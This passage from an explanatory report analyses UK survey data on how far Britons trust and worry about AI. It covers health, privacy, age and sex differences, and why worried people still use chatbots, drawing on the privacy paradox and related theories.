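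AI gives criminals new methods. In 2024 the British engineering firm Arup confirmed it was the victim of a fraud in which an employee in Hong Kong transferred about £20 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues. A single large case is little evidence of how common such fraud is, and the surveys measure only expectations. Official counts would probably miss much of it, because someone who receives a convincing scam email usually can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

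The 63% who think AI could increase their chances of experiencing cybercrime are probably right, since AI makes it easier to write persuasive messages and imitate voices, but how much it adds to any one person's risk is unknown. Surveillance is easier to document. Several British police forces, including London's Metropolitan Police, use live facial recognition to compare passers-by with lists of wanted people. Avoiding chatbots doesn't protect people from cloned voices or police cameras, so those who worry mainly about fraud or surveillance have little reason to stop using ChatGPT.

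## How far do Britons trust AI, and with what?

In October 2026, YouGov named trust and privacy as main concerns about AI. Trusting AI can mean believing a chatbot's answers, letting it book a holiday, or having confidence in the company that makes it. Most Britons have reservations about all three, and they are warier of AI that takes actions than of AI that only gives information.

The fullest British figures come from YouGov's December 2025 poll. On 4 December YouGov asked 1,287 adults the general questions, and on 8 December it asked 1,187 adults about AI taking action.

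| Trust in AI | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| To give information or recommendations | 28% | 42% |
| To make decisions or take actions | 14% | 60% |
| In the technology sector | 28% | 38% |
| In the health sector | 18% | 48% |
| In financial services | 15% | 53% |

No business sector reached a positive balance. Technology came closest, and entertainment, restaurants and shops did slightly worse. Compared with a year earlier, 20% of people said they trusted AI more and 24% said they trusted it less, a gap about as large as chance alone could produce.

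### Believing the answers

Only 3% of adults trusted information from AI "a lot", while 22% did not trust it at all and 26% were neutral. Even among people aged 25 to 34, the most trusting group, 41% trusted it and 34% did not.

Enock and Margetts got a very different result in the same month. Between 63% and 71% of their respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat for information on elections, health, legal matters, climate change and public services. The share fell below half only for advice on personal relationships, where it was 38%.

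Part of the gap arises because Enock and Margetts gave people four options, from "not at all" to "very much", with no neutral one. If YouGov's neutral respondents had been made to choose and had split like everyone else, trust would have risen from 28% to about 40%. Even if all of them had chosen trust, it would have reached only 54%. The rest probably comes from Enock and Margetts asking about particular topics instead of AI in general, and from their Prolific sample, which included many regular chatbot users, who were much more likely to trust the answers. YouGov's figure is the better guide to the whole population.

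The Oxford study is more useful for comparing chatbots with other sources. On health, 97% of respondents trusted experts at least somewhat, followed by online search (82%), friends and family (80%), chatbots (67%), newspapers and television (42%), and social media (19%). Because the respondents were keen users, chatbots' lead over newspapers and television might well shrink in a more typical sample. But if even keen users trust chatbots less than online search, the wider public probably does too.

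Search engines and chatbots are no longer fully separate, though. *Do the British public trust search engine AI summaries?* (Pheby, February 2025) reported that 53% of Britons had often seen AI summaries above their search results. Of those who had seen them, 52% found them useful and 32% did not. Some of the trust people place in "online search" is therefore trust in AI-written text.

### Letting AI act

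In YouGov's survey, 1% of British adults trusted AI a lot to make decisions or take actions and 13% trusted it somewhat, a total of 14%. The article's summary gives 18%, which was probably copied by mistake from YouGov's matching American article. The two articles also give identical sample sizes for both days, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the British sample sizes may be wrong too. The 60% of Britons who distrust AI to make decisions or take actions is a safer figure to quote. In the American poll, it was 53%.

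Young people were only a little more willing. Among those aged 18 to 24, 20% trusted AI to act and 56% did not.

When YouGov asked which tasks people would never trust AI with, 72% chose acting on their behalf without prior approval for each action. Majorities also chose political decisions (66%), financial decisions (64%), handling sensitive personal data (63%) and operating a vehicle without human oversight (62%). Fewer ruled out travel decisions (42%) or refereeing professional sport (38%). Only 8% said there was no task they would rule out.

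The 72% figure is compatible with people accepting an assistant that finds a flight and waits for permission before paying. People seem to object mainly to losing the chance to say no. EY's *UK embraces AI at scale* (2026), based on a survey of 1,000 UK consumers, is consistent with this. In that survey, 74% had used AI in the past six months, but 14% would be comfortable relying on fully autonomous systems.

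Concern that AI could eventually threaten humanity may add to this reluctance. In YouGov's December poll, 75% had this concern, including 29% who were very concerned.

### Which tasks people would hand over

In June 2026 the ONS asked the opposite question, which tasks people would trust AI to carry out. About a third (32%) chose none. The tasks chosen most often were customer service and support (27%), scientific research (25%) and creative tasks (24%). Few people chose decision-making in business (7%), caregiving (5%) or decision-making in government (4%).

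The ONS asked which tasks people would trust AI with, while YouGov asked which they would never trust it with. Someone with no firm view about AI in government would leave the box blank in either survey. The ONS would count them as not trusting AI with the task, and YouGov would count them as not having ruled it out. In the ONS survey, 4% would trust AI with government decisions, and in YouGov's, 66% would never trust it with political ones, which leaves roughly 30% somewhere in between. That figure is approximate because the wording differs.

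People are also much more open to AI in government when it isn't making the decisions. ONS (2025) found that in August 2025, 29% of adults agreed that they trusted the government to use AI for some of its tasks, and 43% disagreed. "Some of its tasks" could mean sorting letters or summarising consultation responses, with an official still in charge.

### The companies behind it

Most Britons have a negative opinion of AI companies, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, published around the start of October 2026. Tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular. Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five "aren't fans" of the big AI firms.

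Dislike of AI companies doesn't seem to extend to their best-known product, ChatGPT. TechRadar's *It's not just you*, which also drew on 2026 YouGov data, reported largely positive views of ChatGPT, with consumer trust generally above average. A person can find ChatGPT useful for writing letters and still resent the industry over job losses, data centres or the use of other people's writing.

Whether people like a company is also a poor measure of whether they trust it, since they can dislike a bank and still expect it to look after their money. EY asked more directly about data, and found that 43% trusted companies to manage AI-related data effectively, while 41% trusted governments to do so.

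DSIT found that people's comfort with organisations using data depends on the purpose. When organisations use data to uncover patterns and trends, 75% of adults were comfortable with the public sector doing so and 72% with government, but only 54% with businesses. When organisations use the data they collect to make better decisions and deliver services, the figures were 79% for the public sector and 77% for both government and businesses. Those questions were about data in general, but they suggest that people object less to companies having data than to companies exploring it for their own purposes. Only 24% of Britons told YouGov that they favoured industry self-regulation and voluntary codes.

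### Health, where distrust and use meet

Health is a good test of what distrust means in practice, because mistakes can be serious and many people already ask chatbots for health advice. Only 18% of Britons trust AI in the health sector, but that term covers everything from booking appointments to reading scans.

King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports a March 2026 online survey of 2,093 adults about more specific situations. The public was evenly split on whether the NHS should use AI to help staff with clinical decisions, with 37% in favour and 38% against. Support was twice as high as trust in YouGov's poll, probably because the AI here assists a professional.

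King's also asked whether people would trust a doctor or an AI system more to get the right outcome. For psychological therapy, 78% chose the doctor and 5% the AI. For spotting skin cancer in photographs, a narrower task, 51% chose the doctor, 17% the AI, and 27% trusted both about the same. For predicting who is most at risk of a stroke, 58% chose the doctor, but this fell to 45% in the half of the sample told that the doctor was at the end of a long, busy shift. So trust in AI depends partly on the alternative, which in an overstretched health service may be a tired doctor or a long wait.

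Better accuracy alone might not persuade people to trust AI. If an NHS-approved AI disagreed with their doctor's diagnosis, 55% would want a second doctor to review it, and 26% would leave the decision to their own doctor. Only 7% would follow the AI if evidence showed it was more accurate than doctors in that type of case. People may want someone they can question and hold responsible. If a doctor using AI missed a problem in a scan, 34% would hold the doctor or other professional most responsible, while 6% would hold the company that developed the AI most responsible.

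#### Older people trust AI diagnosis more

In most surveys, older people are warier of AI than younger people, but medical diagnosis is an exception. In June 2026, 29% of people aged 70 and over told the ONS that they would trust AI with medical diagnoses and treatment decisions, compared with 13% of those aged 16 to 29. For customer service, 14% of the oldest group and 33% of the youngest would trust it.

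King's College London found something similar with a different sample and question. In its survey, 49% of those aged 18 to 24 opposed AI in clinical decisions, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. Only 222 respondents were aged 18 to 24, but the difference is still too large to put down to chance.

Yet the over-65s were also the most insistent on human review, with 47% saying a healthcare professional would always have to check an AI's decisions about their care, compared with 21% of those aged 18 to 24. Both results might be explained if older people picture AI as hospital equipment, like a scanner, with a doctor reading the results. The definition the ONS showed its respondents listed "medical diagnostic tools" as an example. Younger people may be more likely to picture ChatGPT, whose mistakes they have seen for themselves. Neither survey asked what people had in mind, so this is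 a guess.

#### Asking a chatbot anyway

In the King's survey, 15% of adults had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or other NHS service, and 25% had used one in addition to doing so. One in ten had used a chatbot for mental health support instead of going to a trained professional. According to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Can you spot health misinformation*, 16% of UK adults regularly get health information from AI tools.

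People rarely turn to AI for health advice because they trust its answers. King's asked users for their top three reasons, and 46% chose convenience, 45% curiosity, and 39% uncertainty about whether the problem was serious enough for a GP. A quarter said they were waiting too long for the NHS, and only 14% thought the advice would be good enough. In July 2026, YouGov's respondents most often chose availability at any time as an advantage of AI tools (37%), followed by low cost (28%) and speed (23%), while 39% saw no advantage.

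Most users seem to treat a chatbot as a first step. Of those who had used one for health advice, 76% said it had encouraged them to seek professional help at some point. But 21% of them, or roughly 9% of all adults, had decided against seeking help because of something in a chatbot's answer. Some will have had only a cold and avoided an unnecessary appointment, but King's points out that without a clinician involved, there is no way to know how many had something worse.

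### Using a tool without trusting it

In YouGov's December poll, 59% of adults had used AI tools in the past year and 28% trusted AI's information. So at least 31% of adults, more than half of all users, had used AI without saying they trusted its information. Some of them were neutral, and the totals don't show how many actively distrusted it.

This can be perfectly sensible if the user can check the result. Suppose that a complaint letter takes 30 minutes to write by hand, and that getting a draft from a chatbot and reading it carefully takes 10. If one draft in five is useless and the user then has to start again, the average time is:

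10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 minutes

The chatbot still saves 14 minutes. In this example, it would save time as long as fewer than two in three drafts were useless. The user only needs to recognise a bad draft, which is fairly easy for someone who knows what they are complaining about.

An action is different because the user may discover the mistake only after paying for it. Suppose an AI agent saves 20 minutes by booking a flight, and a wrong, non-refundable ticket costs £200. If one booking in 50 is wrong, the average loss is £4 a booking, which some people would accept to save the time. If one in five is wrong, the average loss is £40, which hardly anyone would accept. An approval step lets the user check the booking like a draft and spot the wrong date before any money leaves the account. So it's consistent to use ChatGPT every week and be among the 72% who would never let AI act without approval.

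Answers to factual questions are harder to check than letters. People often ask because they don't know the answer, and checking it properly can take as long as finding it without AI. Health advice is even harder to check, because a wrong answer about a symptom can look as convincing as a right one, and the person may not find out it was wrong for months.

### How often are the answers wrong?

People who doubt AI's answers have good reason to, although error rates vary enormously with the question and the model.

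*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested how well ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them and major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. The companies have since released much better models, so these rates are probably lower now. News is also a demanding test because the facts keep changing.

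King's College London cites evidence that chatbots misdiagnose up to 80% of early medical cases. That figure is the worst result, and early cases are presumably hard because little is yet known about the patient, so it does not mean that four out of five answers about health are false.

According to Mayo Clinic's *Thinking about AI to diagnose symptoms?*, the limited research so far suggests that users often leave out details the AI needs to assess their symptoms, whereas a professional knows what to ask. A chatbot also can't physically examine a patient with, for example, a painful hip.

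In an Oxford-led experiment published in 2026, 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios and tried to work out what might be wrong. When the researchers entered the scenarios directly, the AI models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Participants who consulted the same models did so in at most about a third of cases, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But a model that scores well on a medical test won't necessarily give good advice to someone typing in symptoms at home.

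A cautious user can allow for all this by treating the answer as a list of things to ask a doctor about, but not everyone is cautious. Deloitte's *Digital Consumer Trends* found that 26% of generative AI users in the UK had asked it for health advice, and that 38% of those believed the information was always factually accurate. People who believe this are a minority even among users, but they have little reason to check an answer before acting on it.

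## Are the people who worry the same people who use AI?

The people who worry about AI and the people who use it are largely the same. Most regular users have some worry about AI, although they worry less than people who don't use it. The evidence for this comes from other surveys, because YouGov's October headline isn't enough to establish it.

### What two percentages can show

Suppose that a share C of the public worries about AI and a share U uses it every week. The share who do both must lie within these limits:

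max(0, C + U − 100%) ≤ share who do both ≤ min(C, U)

The upper limit is the smaller of the two groups. To find the lower limit, we can use 50% for U, from YouGov's October survey, and 75% for C, the share who told YouGov in December 2025 that they were concerned AI could threaten humanity. Out of 100 people, 75 worry and 25 don't. Even if all 25 unworried people used AI every week, the other 25 weekly users would have to be worried. So between 25% and 50% of adults do both, and at least half of weekly users worry.

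In June 2026, 38% of people told the ONS that AI brings more risks than benefits. With C at 38%, the sum 38 + 50 − 100 is negative, so the lower limit is zero. Anywhere from none to 76% of weekly users (38 out of 50) could hold this view.

These calculations are only illustrative because they combine different polls. The first also depends heavily on U. If U is 35%, the weekly use that Ipsos found in 2025, the overlap could be as low as 10% of adults, or 29% of weekly users.

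The formula is more useful when both figures come from the same people, as in Verian's *Despite widespread concerns, nearly seven in ten Britons use AI* (2026), which reports its December 2025 survey. Verian found that 75% of adults were very or fairly concerned about people using AI irresponsibly, and that 69% used AI tools for at least one purpose. One adult in ten had never heard of ChatGPT or similar tools, and Verian counted these people as neither concerned nor users. Both groups therefore fall within the remaining 90%, so at least 54% of adults (75 + 69 − 90) used AI and were concerned, which is 78% of users.

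The same reasoning applies to the 43% who used AI tools at least a few times a week. Only about 15% of adults had heard of the tools and were not concerned about irresponsible use. Even if all of them were frequent users, nearly two-thirds of frequent users would still be concerned. The table gives the same minimum for other concerns, calculated from the counts in Verian's tables.

| Concern | Adults very or fairly concerned | Lowest possible share of frequent users |
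|---|---|---|
| People using AI irresponsibly | 75% | 64% |
| AI spreading misinformation | 74% | 63% |
| AI replacing human judgement in critical decisions | 72% | 58% |
| People becoming dependent on AI | 71% | 55% |
| Companies replacing workers with AI | 68% | 49% |
| Accuracy of AI's results | 61% | 33% |

The true shares are probably well above these minimums, which assume that nearly everyone without the concern uses AI several times a week. But most of these concerns are about society, and someone can worry about what other people do with AI without having reservations about their own use. The calculation also doesn't establish any overlap between strong worry and frequent use, because only 40% were "very concerned" about irresponsible use, and 40 + 43 − 90 is below zero.

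### Strongly worried people and AI use

Verian published figures on AI use for one group of strongly worried people, the 38% of adults who were very concerned about people becoming dependent on AI. Of these, 68% used AI tools at least occasionally and 21% used them every day, compared with 69% and 21% of all adults. At first sight, strong worry makes almost no difference to how much people use AI.

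That comparison is slightly misleading, because "all adults" includes the tenth who had never heard of AI tools and so couldn't knowingly use them, while everybody in the very concerned group had heard of them. Among all adults who had heard of the tools, about 76% used them and 24% used them daily.

Excluding the very concerned from that group as well leaves the people who knew about AI tools and were less concerned or unconcerned. Between 77% and 83% of them used the tools, depending on whether users are counted from Verian's question about frequency or its question about purposes. The gap between them and the very concerned is therefore 9 to 15 points, which is more than chance would normally produce in groups of this size. People who are very concerned about dependence are less likely to use AI, but two-thirds of them still use it.

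Verian's tables break the other concerns down by age and sex but not by use, so the same check is possible only for the fifth of adults who used AI for personal, financial or legal advice. Of these, 60% were concerned about accuracy and 75% about AI replacing human judgement in critical decisions, slightly lower than the figures of about 68% and 80% among all adults who had heard of AI tools.

A YouGov article on attitudes to advertising in AI tools gives more detail on users' worries. It covers adults who had used generative AI in the previous three months, who made up 47% of a nationally representative sample. Of these users, 57% were concerned about accuracy, 45% about privacy and data security, 34% about ethical problems such as misinformation or bias, and 33% about becoming too reliant on the tools. Privacy and trust, the two themes of the October headline, are therefore common worries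 among users too.

#### How much less do users worry?

Enock and Margetts compared people who used chatbots at least weekly with everyone else in their sample. Weekly users were less likely to feel worried about the risks. Their odds of worrying, meaning the number who worried for each person who didn't, were about a third of other people's (odds ratio 0.35).

The difference is smaller than the odds ratio of 0.35 makes it sound. In the whole sample, 70% were worried and 68% used chatbots weekly, so the ratio implies that roughly 63% of weekly users worried, compared with 83% of the rest. This estimate ignores the study's adjustments for age, sex, education and politics. The Prolific sample overrepresents chatbot users, but that matters less here than for estimates of overall use.

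In the same sample, 77% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots, so by the overlap formula at least 47% were both enthusiastic and worried.

The difference looks much larger in the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025), which reports an Ipsos survey of 3,727 adults. Among people in work, 56% of those who had not used generative AI in the past year saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it weekly for work. This is probably due in large part to the wording of the question, which set risk against opportunity. Someone who uses AI every day and worries about misinformation can say they are concerned and still see AI as mainly an opportunity.

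So users and non-users will tend to differ when a survey asks them to weigh up AI, but many in both groups will report worries if asked about them. King's College London drew a similar conclusion from its June 2026 survey. Kate Devlin, one of the researchers, said that many people hold both "pro" and "anti" opinions at once, rather than splitting into two camps.

### Age changes use much more than worry

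In the ONS survey, two-thirds of people aged 70 and over had not knowingly used AI in the past year, compared with a fifth of those under 30, but the share who saw more risks than benefits did not differ between age groups. This suggests that worry is not the main thing keeping people away from AI.

| Age | Had not knowingly used AI in past 12 months | Agreed AI will benefit them | Thought AI could put their job at risk |
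|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 29 | 20% | 47% | 47% |
| 30 to 49 | 18% | 45% | 49% |
| 50 to 69 | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| 70 and over | 66% | 16% | 4% |

How much people use AI closely tracks how much they expect to benefit from it. Worry about jobs is highest in the age groups that use AI most, though mainly because few people over 70 have a job to lose. Older people were the most likely to say that AI could not affect their lives for the worse (14% of the over-70s, compared with 5% of those under 50), and many of them seem to see AI as something that affects other people.

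Although worry is equal across age groups, it may still affect who uses AI within them. The most worried 25-year-olds, for example, might be the ones who avoid it. But there are too few young non-users to account for all the worried young people. If about 38% of people under 30 see more risks than benefits and 80% have knowingly used AI, at least 18% fit both descriptions, which is nearly half of those who take the negative view. The same calculation gives a minimum of zero for the over-70s.

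Other surveys' findings on age differ from the ONS's and from one another. The Tony Blair Institute found that only 16% of people aged 16 to 24 saw AI mainly as a risk, rising to 41% of those aged 65 to 74. These figures seem to be about risk to the respondent personally. If so, they resemble the ONS figures on who expects to benefit. The survey is also a year older, and young people may have become more negative since.

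Enock and Margetts found the opposite: the odds of being worried fell by 12% for each extra decade of age. That result compares older and younger people who use chatbots equally often. Older people generally use them less, and people who use them less worry more, so the difference would probably be smaller without adjusting for use. Older people who take online studies for money are also unlikely to be typical of their age group. Even so, King's College London reports that members of Generation Z, born from roughly 1997 onwards, use AI more regularly than older generations but feel its risks outweigh its benefits, and are more likely to limit their use.

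In Verian's survey, the comparison between age groups depends on whether it includes people who had never heard of AI tools. Concern about irresponsible use of AI was lower among people aged 65 and over (72%) than among those aged 18 to 24 (85%). But 23% of the older group had never heard of AI tools, and 93% of those who had were concerned. The younger group included only 103 people, so its figure could easily be several points out. Because the results conflict, the ONS finding of no clear difference is a reasonable summary, and it comes from a large random sample.

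### Women worry more and use AI less

Women were more worried about AI than men and used it less. In the ONS survey, 42% of women and 34% of men thought AI had more risks than benefits. In Verian's survey, 37% of women never used AI tools, compared with 28% of men. Unlike the age figures, these are compatible with worry putting people off using AI.

But men were as likely as women to name each of the harms on the ONS's list. They were more likely, though, to expect AI to benefit them (41% compared with 31%) and to think it could raise their income, improve their job prospects or make them safer. So women may see a worse balance of benefits and harms partly because they see less to gain.

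Strength of feeling probably matters too, but ticking a harm on a list doesn't measure it. Verian measured it and found that 45% of women and 34% of men were very concerned about AI replacing human judgement in critical decisions. The gap was also 11 points for AI replacing workers (44% and 33%), but there was no gap for misinformation (46% for both).

### Does using AI make people trust it?

Frequent users of AI tend to trust its answers more than light users do. In YouGov's survey of generative AI users, 51% of those who used it more than six times a week "somewhat" trusted the output, compared with 23% of those who used it less than once a week. Among the frequent users, 2% did not trust it at all, compared with 11% of the light users.

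The figures for complete trust in AI are less reliable. YouGov gives 8% for frequent users, 1% for light users and 8% for all users. For all three to be right, about 18% of the users in between would have to trust AI completely, more than twice the share among frequent users, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

Enock and Margetts found the same link between use and trust. Weekly users' odds of trusting chatbots were 3.3 to 4.5 times those of other people, depending on the topic. Use predicted trust far better than age, sex, education or politics did.

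YouGov suggests that trust "may be, in part, a function of familiarity". People who start out nervous might relax when they find that the answers are mostly good. But the figures fit the reverse explanation equally well, since people who expect nonsense from a chatbot have little reason to use it often. The Tony Blair Institute calls the relationship "potentially circular". It found that weekly users were 20% more likely to see AI as an opportunity for society after adjusting for age, sex, education, income, occupation and ethnicity. That makes it less likely that the link exists only because some groups, such as well-paid office workers, have both more use for AI and a better opinion of it. The analysis can't show whether the use or the good opinion came first.

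If using AI strongly built trust in it, public trust should have risen as AI spread. By 2025 about three in ten adults had used AI tools, but Turner reports in *New Ofcom Report Lifts Lid on UK's Digital Habits* that people trusted AI no more than in 2023. Experience may have raised trust while bad news lowered it, but trust would also have stayed flat if people never changed their minds.

Suppose 40 people in 100 trust AI. At first 30 people use it, 24 of whom trust it. Then 30 more people start using it, 12 of whom trust it. The share who trust it falls from 80% to 60% among users (36 out of 60) and from 23% to 10% among non-users (4 out of 40). Users are much more likely than non-users to trust AI at both times, although using it hasn't changed anyone's opinion.

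Following the same people over time is a better test. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) surveyed students before they used GitHub Copilot, which suggests computer code, just after they first used it, and after a longer project. Trust tended to rise after first use and fall after extended use. Of the students whose trust rose at first, 49% reported a further rise after the project and 40% a fall.

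Programming students differ from the British public, and they can test code by running it, which nobody can do with pension advice. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that trust simply grows with practice. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but the flat trend in Britain and the students' second thoughts suggest that much of the gap in YouGov's figures comes from trusting people choosing to use AI more. A pollster with a standing panel could check this by surveying the same non-users twice, a year apart, and comparing those who had started using AI with those who hadn't.

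## Why do people use a technology that worries them?

Most worried people who use AI probably do so because it helps them straight away, while the harms they fear are uncertain or outside their control. Many also use it less than they could or keep certain subjects out of their chats. Researchers have tried to explain similar behaviour since the early days of social networks and online shopping. Most of their explanations are about privacy, and they apply fairly well to chatbots but less well to worries about jobs or misinformation.

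### The privacy paradox

The privacy paradox is the observation that people who say they value privacy often give their data away. Susan Barnes, an American communication researcher, helped to popularise the term in a 2006 article about teenagers on social networks such as MySpace. Many of them posted personal details without seeming to realise how public these were. In a study published in 2007, Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne asked students which personal details they would be willing to disclose. Some weeks later, a market researcher asked the same students for those details, and they gave away considerably more than they had said they would.

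*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2014, when 3,108 undergraduates signed up to receive $100 each in bitcoin. During sign-up, the researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses, and offered some students, chosen at random, a pizza to share with those friends. Students could protect their friends by typing in invalid addresses, but the offer of pizza sharply reduced the proportion who did so.

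The researchers also varied the order in which students saw the digital wallets where they could keep their bitcoin. The order affected which wallet students picked, often in conflict with what they had said about privacy. Giving them more information about the trade-offs didn't help.

So a small reward or a little inconvenience can outweigh a stated preference, but that doesn't make the preference insincere. An email address is not very sensitive, and fellow students could probably have looked it up.

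The legal scholar Daniel Solove's broader objection in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) is that a choice in one setting shows how someone judged the risk there, not how much they value privacy in general. A student who hands over a friend's address for a pizza might refuse to hand over their medical records, and might want a law to protect both. Solove also points out that managing privacy company by company is endless, so people who neglect it may still care a great deal.

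People don't put a consistent price on privacy, even within one setting. In an experiment published in 2013, Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave some shoppers at an American mall a $10 gift card that nobody could trace to them, and others a $12 card that linked purchases to their name. Everyone could then swap cards. Of those who started with the untraceable card, 52% kept it, giving up $2 for privacy. Only 10% of those who started with the traceable card swapped it for the untraceable one. Both groups faced the same choice, so the difference came from which card they already had. ChatGPT users also start with the less private option, because the setting that allows training on their chats is on by default.

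#### Does the paradox hold for chatbots?

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, 64% had privacy concerns about their conversations, yet most used ChatGPT at least once a week.

British users take few precautions, according to Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) in *Hoovered up as a data point*. They surveyed 211 people on Prolific who used a chatbot at least once a month. 31% had deleted their chat history, 27% had removed sensitive details from what they typed, and 7% had opted out of training. On average, participants had taken 1.4 of the eight precautions listed.

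But of the ten scenarios Malki and colleagues described, training caused the least concern, with 74% of participants only slightly concerned or not concerned at all. They worried far more about a cyberattack that exposed people's chats (63% were quite or very concerned) and a company selling predictions about their finances to credit agencies (59%). Even when the information was relevant to their task, 93% were not at all willing to give a chatbot their bank details, but only 21% felt that way about their medical history.

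Much of the paradox seems to come from comparing a general worry with a specific choice that has little to do with it. For example, someone who fears fraud can consistently keep their bank details private and leave the training setting on.

### Weighing the benefit against the risk

The privacy calculus is the theory that people disclose data when the benefit they expect exceeds the loss they expect. Tamara Dinev and Paul Hart published an influential version in 2006, based on a survey of 369 Americans about shopping online. In its simplest form, a person discloses something when:

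benefit > probability of harm × size of the loss

Dinev and Hart measured attitudes, such as trust and perceived risk, and found that trust and personal interest could together outweigh perceived risk.

Suppose someone wants a chatbot to explain a hospital letter. The explanation is worth £5 to them, and a leak of the letter with their name on it would be as bad for them as losing £2,000. If the chance of a leak is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is £2, so they paste in the letter. They would decide against it if the chance were above 1 in 400, because the expected loss would then be more than £5 (at 1 in 200, for example, it is £10).

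Few people could say whether the real risk of a leak is above or below 1 in 400. The benefit is obvious, because the explanation appears within seconds. A user who can't picture how a leak would happen may treat the risk as zero, and then any benefit is enough reason for them to use AI.

A distant loss also counts for less. Take the 1 in 200 chance again, but suppose that the harm would come ten years from now and that the person discounts future losses by 10% a year. The expected loss is then:

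£10 / 1.1¹⁰ = £3.86

This is less than £5, so they paste in the letter after all.

They could also delete their name and address first. Suppose this reduces the value of the answer from £5 to £4 but cuts the harm from a leak by nine-tenths. With a 1 in 200 chance of a leak and no delay, the expected loss falls from £10 to £1, leaving them £3 better off. Pasting in the whole letter would leave them £5 worse off, and not asking would leave them where they started. So someone who is worried about privacy can do better by using the chatbot carefully than by ignoring the worry or giving up the chatbot.

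Chatbot users do describe trade-offs like this. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, an earlier study that included interviews with 19 users, found that the users constantly had to balance privacy against usefulness and convenience. Six participants in Malki and colleagues' survey said removing details made the answers less relevant. One worked hard to leave out personal information but found the responses "too generic".

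The ONS figures by age are consistent with the theory too, because use follows expected benefit much more closely than it follows worry.

The main weakness of the privacy calculus is that it can explain almost any choice after the fact. If someone shares the letter, the benefit must have seemed larger than the risk, and if they don't, it must have seemed smaller. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure how large the benefit and risk seem to the person before they choose.

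The theory also assumes that people know what they are trading, since they can't weigh a risk they haven't heard of. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 weekly chatbot users in the UK in the summer of 2024. They found that 54% didn't know whether their data could be used to improve a model, and another 10% believed it wasn't used that way. Three-quarters (76%) weren't sure whether they could opt out. More people may know by now.

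Even people who find the opt-out setting may misunderstand it. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 36% wrongly thought that opting out would also remove what a model had already learned from their chats.

### Giving up, or having no choice

Digital resignation means giving up on protecting one's data because protection seems impossible, without approving of its collection. Nora Draper and Joseph Turow, who study media and marketing, argued in 2019 that companies encourage this feeling, for instance with privacy policies that are hard to understand. A resigned person and a person who doesn't mind will both leave their settings alone, but only the resigned person will tell a pollster that they are unhappy about the data collection.

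Turow, Draper and Michael Hennessy had measured resignation in a 2015 survey of 1,506 Americans. They classed 58% as resigned, meaning that these people wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online but had come to accept that they had little control.

Some British chatbot users feel the same way. Of the 151 participants who gave usable answers to Malki and colleagues' open questions, 14 were cynical about the companies or distrusted them. One justified sharing information by saying their data was already "all over the Internet". Another thought that avoiding the app didn't protect them, because "you're still hoovered up as a data point". This is partly true, since OpenAI also trains its models on public web pages.

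Only fourteen participants expressed resignation, but the researchers didn't ask everyone about it directly, so others might have felt the same way. Distrust made some participants more careful. When asked about possible solutions, 67 people suggested ways for users to protect themselves, mostly by limiting what they tell a chatbot.

A simpler reason for inaction is that people don't know what they can do. Only 61 of the 211 participants had known they could opt out of training. Just 15 had opted out, so at least 46 knew about the setting and left it alone. Some of those 46 may have felt that opting out was pointless, but since training worried few people, many probably didn't mind. The other 150 hadn't heard of the setting, so we can't tell from their inaction how much they care.

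#### AI that comes with something else

Some people use AI because it comes with products they already use. Search engines show AI summaries above the results, phones come with voice assistants, and office software increasingly includes a chatbot. Many of the voice assistant users in the DSIT survey presumably didn't buy their phone to get one.

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) suggests that many people expect to use AI reluctantly. The polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over for the paper in April. Almost half (48%) would rather avoid technologies based on AI, but only 26% disagreed that they would use AI in the future. So at least 22% would rather avoid AI but did not reject using it.

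However, lack of choice explains reading an AI summary better than it explains opening ChatGPT. In Verian's poll, 69% of adults used AI tools for at least one purpose and 58% used them for personal purposes, so at most 11% used them only for work or study. Employers may require some staff to use Copilot, but people who ask a chatbot about a broken boiler choose to do so.

Indirect pressure is harder to rule out. A job applicant who dislikes AI may still use it to write a cover letter because they expect other applicants to do so. They have a choice, but refusing would put them at a disadvantage.

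### Worries that one person can't reduce

Someone who fears that AI will destroy jobs or fill the internet with fakes can't do much to prevent that by giving up ChatGPT. If half of UK adults use AI every week, that is about 27 million people, and one fewer makes no noticeable difference. But the person who quits loses the convenience. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which people might all prefer an outcome that none of them can bring about alone.

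If this is right, worry about jobs should have little effect on how much people use AI. Some results from the April survey by King's College London, which sampled students separately, fit this prediction. Students and workers were about equally worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI (68% and 69%), yet 77% of students used AI for their studies at least a few times a month, while only 46% of workers used it that often for their jobs. By the overlap formula, at least 45% of students (68 + 77 − 100) were worried about job losses and used AI that often.

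People also tend to think that AI harms others more than themselves. When King's asked half of its general sample whether AI tools were making people better or worse at thinking for themselves, 60% said worse. The other half answered the same question about their own thinking, and only 27% said worse. The gap is partly because 18% of the second group didn't use AI tools, but even among the rest, only about a third said their thinking had suffered. People who believe AI mainly harms others have little reason to change their own habits.

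#### Using something they would rather get rid of

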